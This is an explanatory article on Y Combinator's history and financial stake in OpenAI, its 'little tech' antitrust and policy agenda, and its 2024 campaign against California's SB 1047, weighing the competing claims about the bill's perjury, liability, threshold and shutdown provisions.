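# Y Combinator and AI policy: SB 1047, open models and "little tech"

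## Y Combinator and the founding of OpenAI, 2005 to 2019

Y Combinator is a startup accelerator in San Francisco that gives very young companies money, advice and introductions to investors in return for a share of each company. Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell founded it in 2005, and its best-known investments include Airbnb, Stripe and DoorDash. In 2015 its president, Sam Altman, helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Since 2023 Y Combinator has also run a public policy office that claims to speak for "little tech", meaning startups and their backers rather than the largest technology companies. Y Combinator still has a financial interest in OpenAI, which investors now value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

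### How the accelerator earns its money

Y Combinator funds startups in groups called batches. Founders apply, the firm's partners interview them, and the companies that get in spend about three months building their products with the partners' advice. Each batch ends with a Demo Day, when the founders present their companies to investors.

Y Combinator offers every company the same $500,000 investment in two parts, both through a contract called a safe, short for "simple agreement for future equity". Carolynn Levy wrote the first safe at the firm in 2013. According to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, the investor pays now and receives shares later, when the startup first sells stock at a set price. The first $125,000 buys a fixed 7%, which values the company at about $1.8 million. The other $375,000 has no initial valuation. It carries a "most favored nation" clause, which entitles Y Combinator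 to the best terms the startup gives anyone who later invests through a safe. If the next such investor agrees to a valuation cap of $15 million, for example, the $375,000 converts on the same terms into 2.5%, and Y Combinator holds 9.5% before later rounds dilute it.

The offer used to be much smaller. Geoff Ralston, then Y Combinator's president, recalled in *A New Standard Deal* (2020) that the firm began by paying about $20,000 for 6% of a company. He also announced that it would limit its right to invest in a startup's later rounds to 4% of each round, partly so that it could fund as many as 3,000 more companies in the coming years. The firm makes its return when a startup goes public or is acquired. Most startups never get that far, so the model depends on owning small stakes in many companies and on a few of them becoming enormous.

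In an earlier post about the deal, Y Combinator explained that the firm itself had no limited partners, the outside investors who supply a fund's capital without managing it. This left it free to do things like fund nonprofits. But part of each startup investment came from a separate fund that Y Combinator managed, which did have limited partners. Y Combinator's charity passed on donations to OpenAI, and one of its funds also bought a stake.

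### YC Research and the launch of OpenAI

Graham chose Altman, a founder from Y Combinator's first batch, to take over as president in 2014. Altman had larger plans than training entrepreneurs, and Fortune (2016) called him "an empire builder". In October 2015 he announced YC Research, a nonprofit laboratory for work that would not suit a startup, and promised it $10 million of his own money. Its researchers were full-time employees who could receive equity in Y Combinator, according to the encyclopedia article *Y Combinator*. That equity would let them profit if the accelerator's startups did well, regardless of how their own research turned out.

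By then Altman was already planning an AI laboratory. In May 2015 he had emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes (2026) concluded from the trial exhibits that Altman appeared to want to rely heavily on Y Combinator for early support. An undated draft of a launch announcement calls the new laboratory YC AI and names Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. It lists Y Combinator among the donors and puts the total commitment at more than $100 million.

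By the time OpenAI published its announcement on December 11, 2015, the laboratory had its own name, YC Research had replaced Y Combinator in the list of donors, and the commitment had grown to $1 billion. Musk had pushed for the larger figure. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI released in 2024, he argued that $100 million would sound hopeless and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. The announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years.

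Several people from Y Combinator took part in founding OpenAI. Altman became co-chair with Musk. He, Livingston and Peter Thiel, then a part-time partner at Y Combinator, were among the donors. Blackwell, who like Livingston was one of Y Combinator's four founders, joined the founding technical team. Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, which Y Combinator had funded.

OpenAI received far less than $1 billion. Mark Harris of TechCrunch compared Musk's statements with the tax filings in *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). According to CCStartup's summary of his findings, OpenAI's nonprofit took in no more than $133.2 million from its founding through 2021. The figures OpenAI published in March 2024 are close to that, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The best account of Musk's share is the *Order Denying OpenAI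 Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put his donations at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. Altman told the jury in May 2026 that he had given $3.75 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

YC Research's best-documented role was passing other people's money to OpenAI. OpenAI did not yet have the tax status that lets American donors deduct their gifts, so YC.org, the charity that ran YC Research, acted as its "fiscal sponsor", accepting donations on OpenAI's behalf and granting them onward. Musk made his first gifts this way, on OpenAI's instructions. The Musk Foundation gave YC.org $10 million in 2016, and YC.org granted $10 million to OpenAI the same year. Most or all of what looks like Y Combinator's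 charitable contribution may therefore have been Musk's. OpenAI's published total combines all donors except Musk, with no separate figures for Livingston, YC Research or the accelerator.

This arrangement became a legal issue ten years later. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he paid for into a business. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing to sue over the cash donations because they had come through YC.org and charitable funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, not from him directly. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion, noting that no party could point to a case in which the intermediaries had failed to pass on money as directed. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, as recorded in AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, without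 deciding whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

One of the founding commitments in dispute was that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". The term "open source" has since become central to arguments over AI law, and people use it loosely. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. In the strict sense, an open-source model also comes with the training data and code, so that others can study how it was made and rebuild it. Most models that companies advertise as open source are only open-weight.

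### Altman's departure in 2019

Altman ran Y Combinator and co-chaired OpenAI for more than three years. Doing both became harder once OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. Musk left the board in February 2018. That August, Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. On March 6, 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk answered neither, according to the January 2026 order.

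On March 8, two days after that second message, Y Combinator announced in a blog post that Altman would move from president to chairman, which would give him more time for OpenAI. On March 11, OpenAI announced the new subsidiary, with Altman as its chief executive. Ralston became president of Y Combinator that spring, but Altman never became chairman. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that Altman had announced the chairmanship before the firm's partners agreed to it, and that the passage about it was later removed from the post.

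The Washington Post had published a harsher account a month earlier, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. It reported that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco in 2019 to remove Altman from Y Combinator. Its unnamed sources complained that Altman was often absent and put his own projects ahead of the firm.

Graham rejected this in a May 2024 post on X. He wrote that when it became clear that OpenAI would have a for-profit arm run by Altman, Livingston told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he meant to work at OpenAI full time, and Altman agreed. Graham added that the founders would also have accepted Altman staying and finding another chief executive for OpenAI. The post places OpenAI's announcement first, but Y Combinator's came three days earlier. The discrepancy is small, since the plan for the subsidiary had existed on paper since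 the previous summer and Altman's colleagues may well have known of it.

In both versions, the founders of Y Combinator pressed for a decision because Altman had another job. The versions differ on whether he had a real choice and whether the founders had lost confidence in him. No document from the time settles either point, and neither account comes from a neutral party. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and Graham is a friend of Altman's and a founder of a firm with money in OpenAI.

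In April 2026, after The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Graham repeated that Y Combinator had not removed Altman and had not wanted him to leave. Gruber (2026), writing on the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought this was beside the point, because the investigation was about whether people could trust Altman, and Graham had conspicuously not said that they could. Graham came closest to saying so later that month, in a remark quoted by The Ringer (2026) that Altman "is not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley.

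### What Y Combinator still owns

Any stake Y Combinator has in OpenAI must come from an investment in the for-profit side, because the money that passed through YC.org in 2016 went to a nonprofit, whose donors receive no shares. OpenAI said in a 2023 version of its corporate structure page that Altman's only interest in the company was indirect, through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment before he joined full time. If that timing is right, the fund invested while Altman was still running Y Combinator and either co-chairing OpenAI or preparing to lead it.

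Neither company has published the size of the holding. The only figure in circulation comes from one unnamed source, who knows several OpenAI investors and told Gruber that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI. That stake would be worth about $5.1 billion at the spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Gruber also wrote that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake, but this does not follow, because Graham's own portion is unknown. If the shares sit in a fund with limited partners, much of the value belongs to them.

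The 0.6% figure is hard to check from outside. Under OpenAI's 2019 terms, first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so a return of $5.1 billion would have required an investment of at least $51 million, which is not obviously "small". But OpenAI abolished the caps when it reorganized in October 2025, and every holder now has ordinary stock. How the fund's old interest converted is not public. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the OpenAI Foundation at 26%, Microsoft at roughly 27%, and unnamed employees and investors at the other 47%, which could easily include a 0.6% holding.

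Altman's own disclosures have been uneven. When asked at a Senate hearing in May 2023 whether he made a lot of money, he replied, "I have no equity in OpenAI" (PoweredbyAI, *Who trusts Sam Altman?*, 2026). A month later he disclosed more. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reported that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount, through Y Combinator. At the $27 billion valuation, 0.6% of OpenAI would have been worth about $160 million to the whole fund, and Altman's share would have been a fraction of that. The critic Gary Marcus complained in December 2023 that Altman should have told the senators about the interest, and guessed that it might be worth tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that Altman also did not hold the profit-participation units it gave some employees.

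Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised Altman's Senate answer at the trial in May 2026. Altman confirmed under oath that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI, as a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund. According to AIChief, he conceded that he had not mentioned it to the Senate, and said that people generally understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". His 2023 statement was accurate about shares in his own name but incomplete, and a senator with no background in venture capital could hardly have guessed that he had an indirect interest. In October 2026 he was still explaining his lack of equity, this time to Vanity Fair (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second to its mission*).

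The public does not know how much the fund invested or when, what share of the fund belongs to Altman, or how the rest is divided between Y Combinator's partners and outside investors. These details are relevant to the firm's politics because Y Combinator and OpenAI both later opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models. OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026). The listing may not reveal these details, because American rules require a company's prospectus to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5%.

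On May 19, 2026, the day after the verdict, Altman offered every startup in Y Combinator's current batch $2 million in credits for OpenAI's models in exchange for equity. Noqta's *OpenAI Offers YC Startups $2M in Tokens for Equity* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how much equity it wanted, and warned that startups that accept could find it hard to switch suppliers.

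## The "little tech" policy programme, from 2023

In August 2022, Ralston announced in *Welcome Home, Garry Tan* (2022) that Garry Tan would succeed him as Y Combinator's president and chief executive. Tan had gone through the accelerator in 2008 with Posterous, a blogging service he later sold to Twitter. He then worked as a partner at Y Combinator and co-founded the venture capital firm Initialized Capital. He took over early in 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Next Chief, Garry Tan, Is Open to Expansion* (2022) had reported he would.

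Y Combinator had taken only occasional political positions, such as opposing the Stop Online Piracy Act, before Tan hired Luther Lowe as head of public policy in October 2023. Lowe had spent years at Yelp, the review site, publicly attacking Google as a monopoly. According to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*, he said he would work on behalf of both startups and Y Combinator, and called his role "the authentic voice of the startups". He expected to focus on access to talent, access to markets, and AI, though he had not yet finished a listening tour of Y Combinator's founders.

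"Little tech" has no strict definition, and Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* asked whether a startup is still little once Y Combinator or another rich investor has funded it. *Luther Lowe*, his official biography for the technology fair CES, describes him as representing more than 11,000 founders. That is roughly everyone Y Combinator has funded, including those whose companies are now very large.

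### What Tan asked Washington for

Tan went to Washington in May 2024 to meet members of both parties and White House officials. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) listed his requests to them, starting with support for open-source AI. He argued that closed models, which outsiders can use only on the developer's terms, concentrate power in a few companies. A startup that builds on an open model can run and modify it without anyone's permission. Tan defined open source as making a model's underlying code public, and did not mention its weights.

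He also wanted the government to make the largest platforms work with outside products (interoperability) and stop favoring their own (self-preferencing). A startup can have a better product than Google's and still fail if Google ranks its own service first. Investors know this and may decide not to fund the startup. Tan pointed to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a Senate bill against self-preferencing, which he said lobbyists had killed in 2021. That date is wrong, because a group of technology companies was still urging the Senate Judiciary Committee to approve the bill in January 2022, in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *More than 35 Tech Companies Come Out in Support of Klobuchar-Grassley Legislation*. Y Combinator signed the letter, so it held this position before Lowe and Tan joined. Their employers at the time, Yelp and Initialized Capital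 respectively, also signed.

Tan gave examples to a Senate antitrust subcommittee on April 1, 2025. *Testimony of Garry Tan* (Tan, 2025) describes a Y Combinator startup that could detect deepfake phone calls, such as scams aimed at elderly parents, but had to change its business because "dominant platforms" denied it access to an API, which lets one program use another. Tan (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, later explained that Apple does not let any outside app listen to live calls on an iPhone, so the team gave up on the app and sold a service to businesses instead. The rule is a real obstacle, but it applies to all outside apps and was not aimed at this startup. It also protects callers from apps that might eavesdrop on them, which Tan did not discuss.

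His example of self-preferencing was weaker. He told the senators that Apple's control had kept Siri from integrating the latest generative AI, but Apple had connected Siri to OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024. A poor Apple product is also evidence of self-preferencing only if Apple blocks better ones. Beeper, a Y Combinator startup that tried to connect different messaging services, fits his argument better, since he said Apple's restrictions had effectively shut it out of the market.

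In May 2025 Y Combinator made the same complaint in a brief it filed in the government's monopoly case against Google. According to Outlook Business' *Y Combinator Labels Google a “Monopolist” That “Stunted” Startup Growth*, the firm argued that Google's dominance had created a "kill zone" that deterred investors, including Y Combinator, from funding search and AI startups that might challenge it. The claim is plausible for search engines but harder to accept for AI in general, because Tan had written a year earlier that almost all the companies Y Combinator was funding had something to do with AI. The brief also served Y Combinator's financial interest in OpenAI, whose ChatGPT competes with Google.

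Tan also asked for an "open and neutral app ecosystem" in which developers can deal directly with their customers. Apple takes up to 30% of what a developer earns from digital sales inside an iPhone app, and for years it stopped developers from telling customers that they could pay elsewhere. In 2021 a court ordered Apple to allow such messages. Apple then charged up to 27% on purchases made through links to outside payment options, which left developers with little reason to use them. In April 2025 the court found that Apple had willfully violated the order and told it to allow the links without a fee.

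Apple appealed, and Y Combinator filed a brief that August supporting Apple's opponent, the game company Epic Games. According to MacRumors' *Y Combinator Files Brief Supporting Epic Games* (2025), Y Combinator said it had "long been hesitant" to back businesses that had to pay Apple's fee, and that the new order had already renewed investors' interest in them. Several readers of the article objected that Apple charges small developers 15%, and charges the higher rate only after the first million dollars. Most companies straight out of a batch would therefore pay half the fee the brief complained about. But investors at that stage are paying for a company's potential, and a successful company would soon owe the full rate.

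Tan also asked for an end to noncompete agreements, which forbid employees to join or start a rival company when they leave. Without them, an engineer can leave a large company to found a competitor, and a startup can hire people who know the field. California already refuses to enforce most of these agreements, so a national ban would mainly help startups recruit in other states. Tan praised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, for a rule that he said banned noncompetes without exceptions, though it left existing agreements with senior executives in force. The rule never took effect, because a federal court in Texas struck it down in August 2024, and the FTC dropped its appeal a year later.

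Immigration is the other half of what Tan and Lowe call access to talent. Tan said he had raised it in Washington, but his list contains no specific proposal. In a May 22 interview, the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024), he asked how the country could "legalize skilled immigration". He estimated that 40 to 50% or more of the people who came to Y Combinator were immigrants or from abroad. Looser visa rules would give the firm more founders to choose from and its startups more potential employees.

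### Andreessen Horowitz's version

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. On July 5, 2024, a month after Tan's post, they published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which introduced "Little Tech" as "our term for tech startups". Tan had been using the term in public since at least May, and in 2025 he told the Senate that it was his name for tech startups.

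Both programs present startups as the source of American technological leadership and claim that large companies use regulation to keep new ones out. They also call for more skilled immigration and warn that AI rules could hurt startups.

Andreessen and Horowitz disagree with Tan about the main threat to startups. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that "bad government policies" are the biggest danger. They complained about investigations of cryptocurrency companies, pressure on banks to drop certain customers, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold). They described incumbents as trying to "strangle startup competition in the cradle", but asked for no new powers to stop them. Tan told the Senate that the problem was "unchecked concentration of power in big tech", and asked for stronger antitrust enforcement and new legislation.

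Andreessen and Horowitz differed from Y Combinator on European regulation. They wanted the American government to help its technology companies succeed against "a regulation-crazed EU". Y Combinator wrote to the White House in March 2025 to defend the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors and restricts how they favor their own services. Tan told Senator Amy Klobuchar that such measures helped American startups, and that trade policy should leave room for similar rules in the United States.

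Acquisitions are the most awkward subject for both firms, which profit when a large company buys one of their startups. Andreessen and Horowitz accused regulators of "punitively blocking" such sales. Lowe acknowledged the problem when he was hired, telling Axios that many venture capitalists "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them". He saw no conflict with his views on antitrust, because a startup that wants to sell does better with five possible buyers than with one.

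Dave Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, thinks the talk of competition is mostly a pretext. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), he pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had put nearly $50 million into political action committees within months, most of it into one representing the cryptocurrency industry. In April 2025 he extended the criticism to Tan, telling Gazetteer SF that the movement was "arguing for the right for Big Tech to take over Little Tech firms". But the passage he cited came from Andreessen Horowitz's agenda, and Tan did not ask the government to approve more mergers in either his post or his testimony.

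Tan did not ask for tighter limits on mergers either, and that omission gives Karpf a better case. Open APIs, rules against self-preferencing, lower app store fees and a ban on noncompetes would all leave Google and Apple free to buy startups. When Senator Cory Booker asked him about breaking up the big companies, Tan replied that his deepfake example would not necessarily require Apple to sell anything. Y Combinator does disagree with Andreessen Horowitz about antitrust, and has taken its side to court, but it has chosen the parts of antitrust policy that cost its own investors least.

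Despite their disagreement, both firms later became partners in the American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition that opposes many state AI laws.

### Lina Khan's FTC

Lina Khan chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025 and was one of the country's best-known critics of large technology companies. Tan interviewed her on stage at Y Combinator's San Francisco office shortly after Lowe's appointment, and the firm published the recording as *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023). In February 2024 Khan spoke in Washington at RemedyFest, a conference that Y Combinator hosted with the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta. Tan later named Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and J.D. Vance, a Republican, as highlights of the event.

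*Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), delivered at RemedyFest, argues for the kind of antitrust action Y Combinator favors. Khan cited research showing that young and small companies produced a wave of inventions after the government, in 1956, let AT&T stay whole but required it to license its existing patents for free. She argued that the 1998 case against Microsoft likewise cleared the way for Google, and Tan told the Senate much the same a year after her speech. Khan also warned that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", and described an FTC inquiry into partnerships between the big cloud companies and AI developers, including OpenAI.

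Khan returned to Y Combinator on July 25, 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she explained that the FTC prefers the term "open-weights models" because the usual definition of open source does not fit AI neatly. She saw several ways such models could help startups. They spare a startup the cost of training its own model, so it can spend its investors' money on a product, and they protect it from a supplier that suddenly raises its prices. Many of Y Combinator's own companies face that risk because they build on OpenAI's closed models.

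Khan also had reservations. She warned that a company may release open models to attract developers, then close them once it dominates the market, and accused Meta of doing something similar with apps on Facebook. A license can also forbid developers to use a model in ways that compete with its owner. Criminals, she said, were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. "This isn't speculation," she added. Seven weeks earlier, Tan had written that concerns about open models in the hands of bad actors had "so far proven to be overblown". Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) led with her support for open models, the main point of her speech, but she gave Y Combinator a more qualified endorsement than the headline suggests.

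The firm kept up its contacts with the FTC after Donald Trump returned to office. Khan and her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, both spoke at Y Combinator's Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington on April 2, 2025. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Teresa Ribera of the European Commission also spoke. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told the audience that AI had to make working people more prosperous, according to his office's *Hawley Calls for ‘Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing’ Future at Tech Conference* (2025).

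They agreed on little beyond disliking the largest companies. Axios' *A peek inside the left and right's shaky antitrust coalition* (2025) reported that most Republicans were skeptical of new antitrust laws, which Tan had asked for the day before. Khan said Trump's recent firing of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners was at odds with any serious effort against monopolies. Bannon accused Elon Musk and Peter Thiel of wanting "techno feudalism".

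### Tan on the risks of AI

Tan gave his fullest statement on AI risk in his Economic Club interview of May 2024. He said there "likely are risks around bioterror" and cyberattacks, and that "regulation is likely necessary" for the worst harms. He broadly supported the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was developing voluntary AI safety guidance, and thought large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI were on the right track. He also praised Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, for approaching the subject thoughtfully.

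He was more afraid of a bad response to these risks. If lawmakers tried to address "a sci-fi concern", he said, they might leave the world with only a few models, whose owners could charge everyone else whatever they liked. He had "nightmares" about a single winner taking the whole market. As an example of bad regulation, he cited a group of California bills, some of them from San Francisco. He did not name them, but SB 1047 came from a San Francisco senator, and Y Combinator organized a letter against it the following month.

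Tan did not explain which dangers count as science fiction, or what evidence would show that one needs regulation. This matters because an engineered pandemic was one of the main harms that SB 1047's supporters hoped to prevent. His June 3 post was also more dismissive than the interview twelve days earlier, but the two can be reconciled because the post was about harm from open models so far and the interview was about what might happen later.

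An audience member who ran EqualAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, asked Tan how he taught the subject to founders whose companies were struggling to survive. Tan answered that Y Combinator refuses to fund products it considers bad for society, but he gave no example of guidance for the companies it does fund. He also thought it was probably good that several leading AI laboratories were public benefit corporations, which may pursue a social purpose alongside profit. A friend of his had chosen that form for Vicarious, an AI company that Google later bought, in case it ever built AI as capable as a human.

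People have sometimes linked Tan with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible and regards AI safety as an adversary. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* named him among several technology figures whose attention the movement had caught and said some of them had put "e/acc" in their online profiles, but this is weak evidence of his own views. Tan may also have wanted rapid progress, but his position in May 2024 differed from the movement's in that he supported federal safety standards and feared a monopoly over AI.

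By August 2026 Tan was talking mostly about the pace of economic change. In a conversation with Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, he said that AI agents could make a person 400 times as productive as they had been nine months earlier. But he expected society to change more slowly than people imagine, with the largest transformation taking perhaps 20 years, according to Sina Finance's *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan：不要追热点，AI让个人能力放大400倍，创业者要比任何时候都更有野心* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *AI颠覆没那么快，官僚体系会拖慢它20年* reported that he blamed the delay on bureaucracy, regulation and inertia in large companies, and saw it as a reason for optimism. An accelerationist would more likely see it as a problem to solve. His forecast about how quickly offices adopt AI has little bearing on the dangers he had acknowledged in 2024, such as bioterrorism, which could arise before large companies reorganize.

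### What the firm has at stake

Y Combinator's income now depends heavily on AI. When Lowe joined in 2023, more than half the companies in its latest batch described themselves as working on AI or something related. In June 2024 Tan expected to fund more than 500 companies that year, and wrote that almost all of them were "related to AI in some way". The second description is much looser, so the two figures can't be compared to measure how fast the share grew. At the standard $500,000 each, 500 companies would cost $250 million, and the return on most of that money would depend on how cheaply and freely startups can use AI.

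The firm also tries to influence what founders build by publishing Requests for Startups, lists of ideas it would like to fund. At the Economic Club, Tan mentioned one in which his partner Jared Friedman had asked for companies working on defense. Tan also cited a startup from the previous batch that made night-vision equipment from ordinary sensors. When the conversation turned to responsible AI, he did not mention any request for work on safety.

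Tan told the same audience that he would rather see 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than 10 worth a trillion. Both add up to $10 trillion, but an investor with small stakes in thousands of startups does far better in the first case. Unusually, Y Combinator could also profit from the second, through its stake in OpenAI. But its support for open models, which compete with the closed models OpenAI sells, puts the interests of the startups that buy AI ahead of those of the firm's most valuable AI company.

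## The campaign against SB 1047 in 2024

The first large campaign by Y Combinator's policy office was against SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. Wiener wanted the developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The California Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Y Combinator came out against it in June, when it was before the Assembly, the lower house.

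### What the bill required in June 2024

The Assembly amended the bill on June 20, and that version was still current when Wiener answered Y Combinator on July 1. It applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations took on the same duties.

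Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor copies and modified versions of it would pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that the model committed on its own, as well as other harms of similar severity. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

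Each year the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying, and describe the harms the model might reasonably cause. The certificates went to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. California's attorney general could sue violators for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million. A court could order a developer to delete a model only if someone had suffered physical harm or property loss, or if public safety was in imminent danger.

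### The founders' letter

Y Combinator wrote an open letter to California lawmakers and recruited startups to sign it. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported roughly 140 startups, ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* more than 140 companies, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) more than 130 founders. Lowe said the letter came together in under 48 hours. That gave the founders little time to study a long bill that was still changing.

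The signatories welcomed the amendments made so far and said they supported safe AI. They argued that people who misuse AI, rather than the companies that build it, should be held responsible for the harm. They asked for a "more balanced approach" but did not describe one.

On July 1, Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which was running its own campaign against SB 1047, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He later compared the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story* and told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Andreessen Horowitz replied to him on August 2.

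### Checking the letter against the bill

Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, which an honest mistake about a model's risks is not. The bill supports him, since its only criminal penalty applied to what a company certified, not to what its model later did. An executive who lied could have gone to prison, for up to four years according to *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* by Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill.

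Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that executives would have to swear to vague judgments about risk and might face charges for leaving out some unlikely disaster. But by the firm's own account of California law, perjury requires knowing the relevant facts, which protects someone who failed to think of a risk. The firm argued more convincingly that lawyers would probably tell executives to list every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. It also complained that developers would have to certify a product's risks before selling it, but the bill gave them until 30 days after release.

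Wiener was less accurate about civil liability. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill's text at the time allowed the attorney general to sue over any violation and, from 2026, to seek the financial penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Wiener also pointed out that people could already sue any developer whose model injured them. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users often rule out such claims for purely financial losses. Those contracts do limit claims under existing law, but they would not stop a lawsuit by the victims of an attack, who have no contract with the developer.

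The letter's weakest claim is about ordinary software. Y Combinator warned that the "frontier model" designation could plausibly cover Google's search algorithm or a social network's recommendations, and that courts might apply the bill to "even pedestrian software". The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include a recommendation algorithm. But a developer had no safety duties unless its model also crossed both thresholds, and Wiener noted that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz repeated the complaint about the definition without addressing the thresholds. Its objection to "reasonable assurance" was stronger, because the bill said only that the term did not mean full or practical certainty.

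Y Combinator reasonably argued that a fixed compute threshold might be a poor guide to what future models could do. Wiener replied that he understood the concern, that President Biden's executive order used the same figure, and that the Frontier Model Division could change it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had raised the same problem before the letter became public, noting that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous and that one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The Assembly therefore told the new agency to update the threshold by 2027 and every year after that, but the agency could not change the $100 million minimum for newly trained models.

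Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "arbitrary and shifting" and wrote that the bill placed no guardrails on the agency. The bill did include some, requiring the agency to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards and to consult academics, industry and open-source developers. The firm also mistakenly cited three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence of how quickly the bill's coverage would spread. That figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the three had been trained from scratch.

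Neither side described the bill's geographic reach correctly. Y Combinator claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", which would give developers a reason to leave. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) contains neither an exemption for developers outside the state nor a clause about doing business in California. Courts would have had to decide whether the law applied outside California, and Andreessen Horowitz, which noticed the gap, argued that they would presume it did not.

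The firm had only weak evidence that developers would leave. It cited Tesla's move to Texas and job losses in San Francisco and San Jose, none of which had to do with AI safety rules. Its examples of Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union were more relevant, but they didn't show either company moving its laboratories.

Finally, Y Combinator warned that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluations could amount to "a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener answered that developers only had to be able to shut down models they still controlled, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the words about control appeared only in the clause on derivatives, so the shutdown duty still applied to every covered model. The firm was right about where the words appeared, but Wiener's reading is better because the bill counted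 even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A downloaded copy therefore fell under the clause that limited the duty to models the developer controlled.

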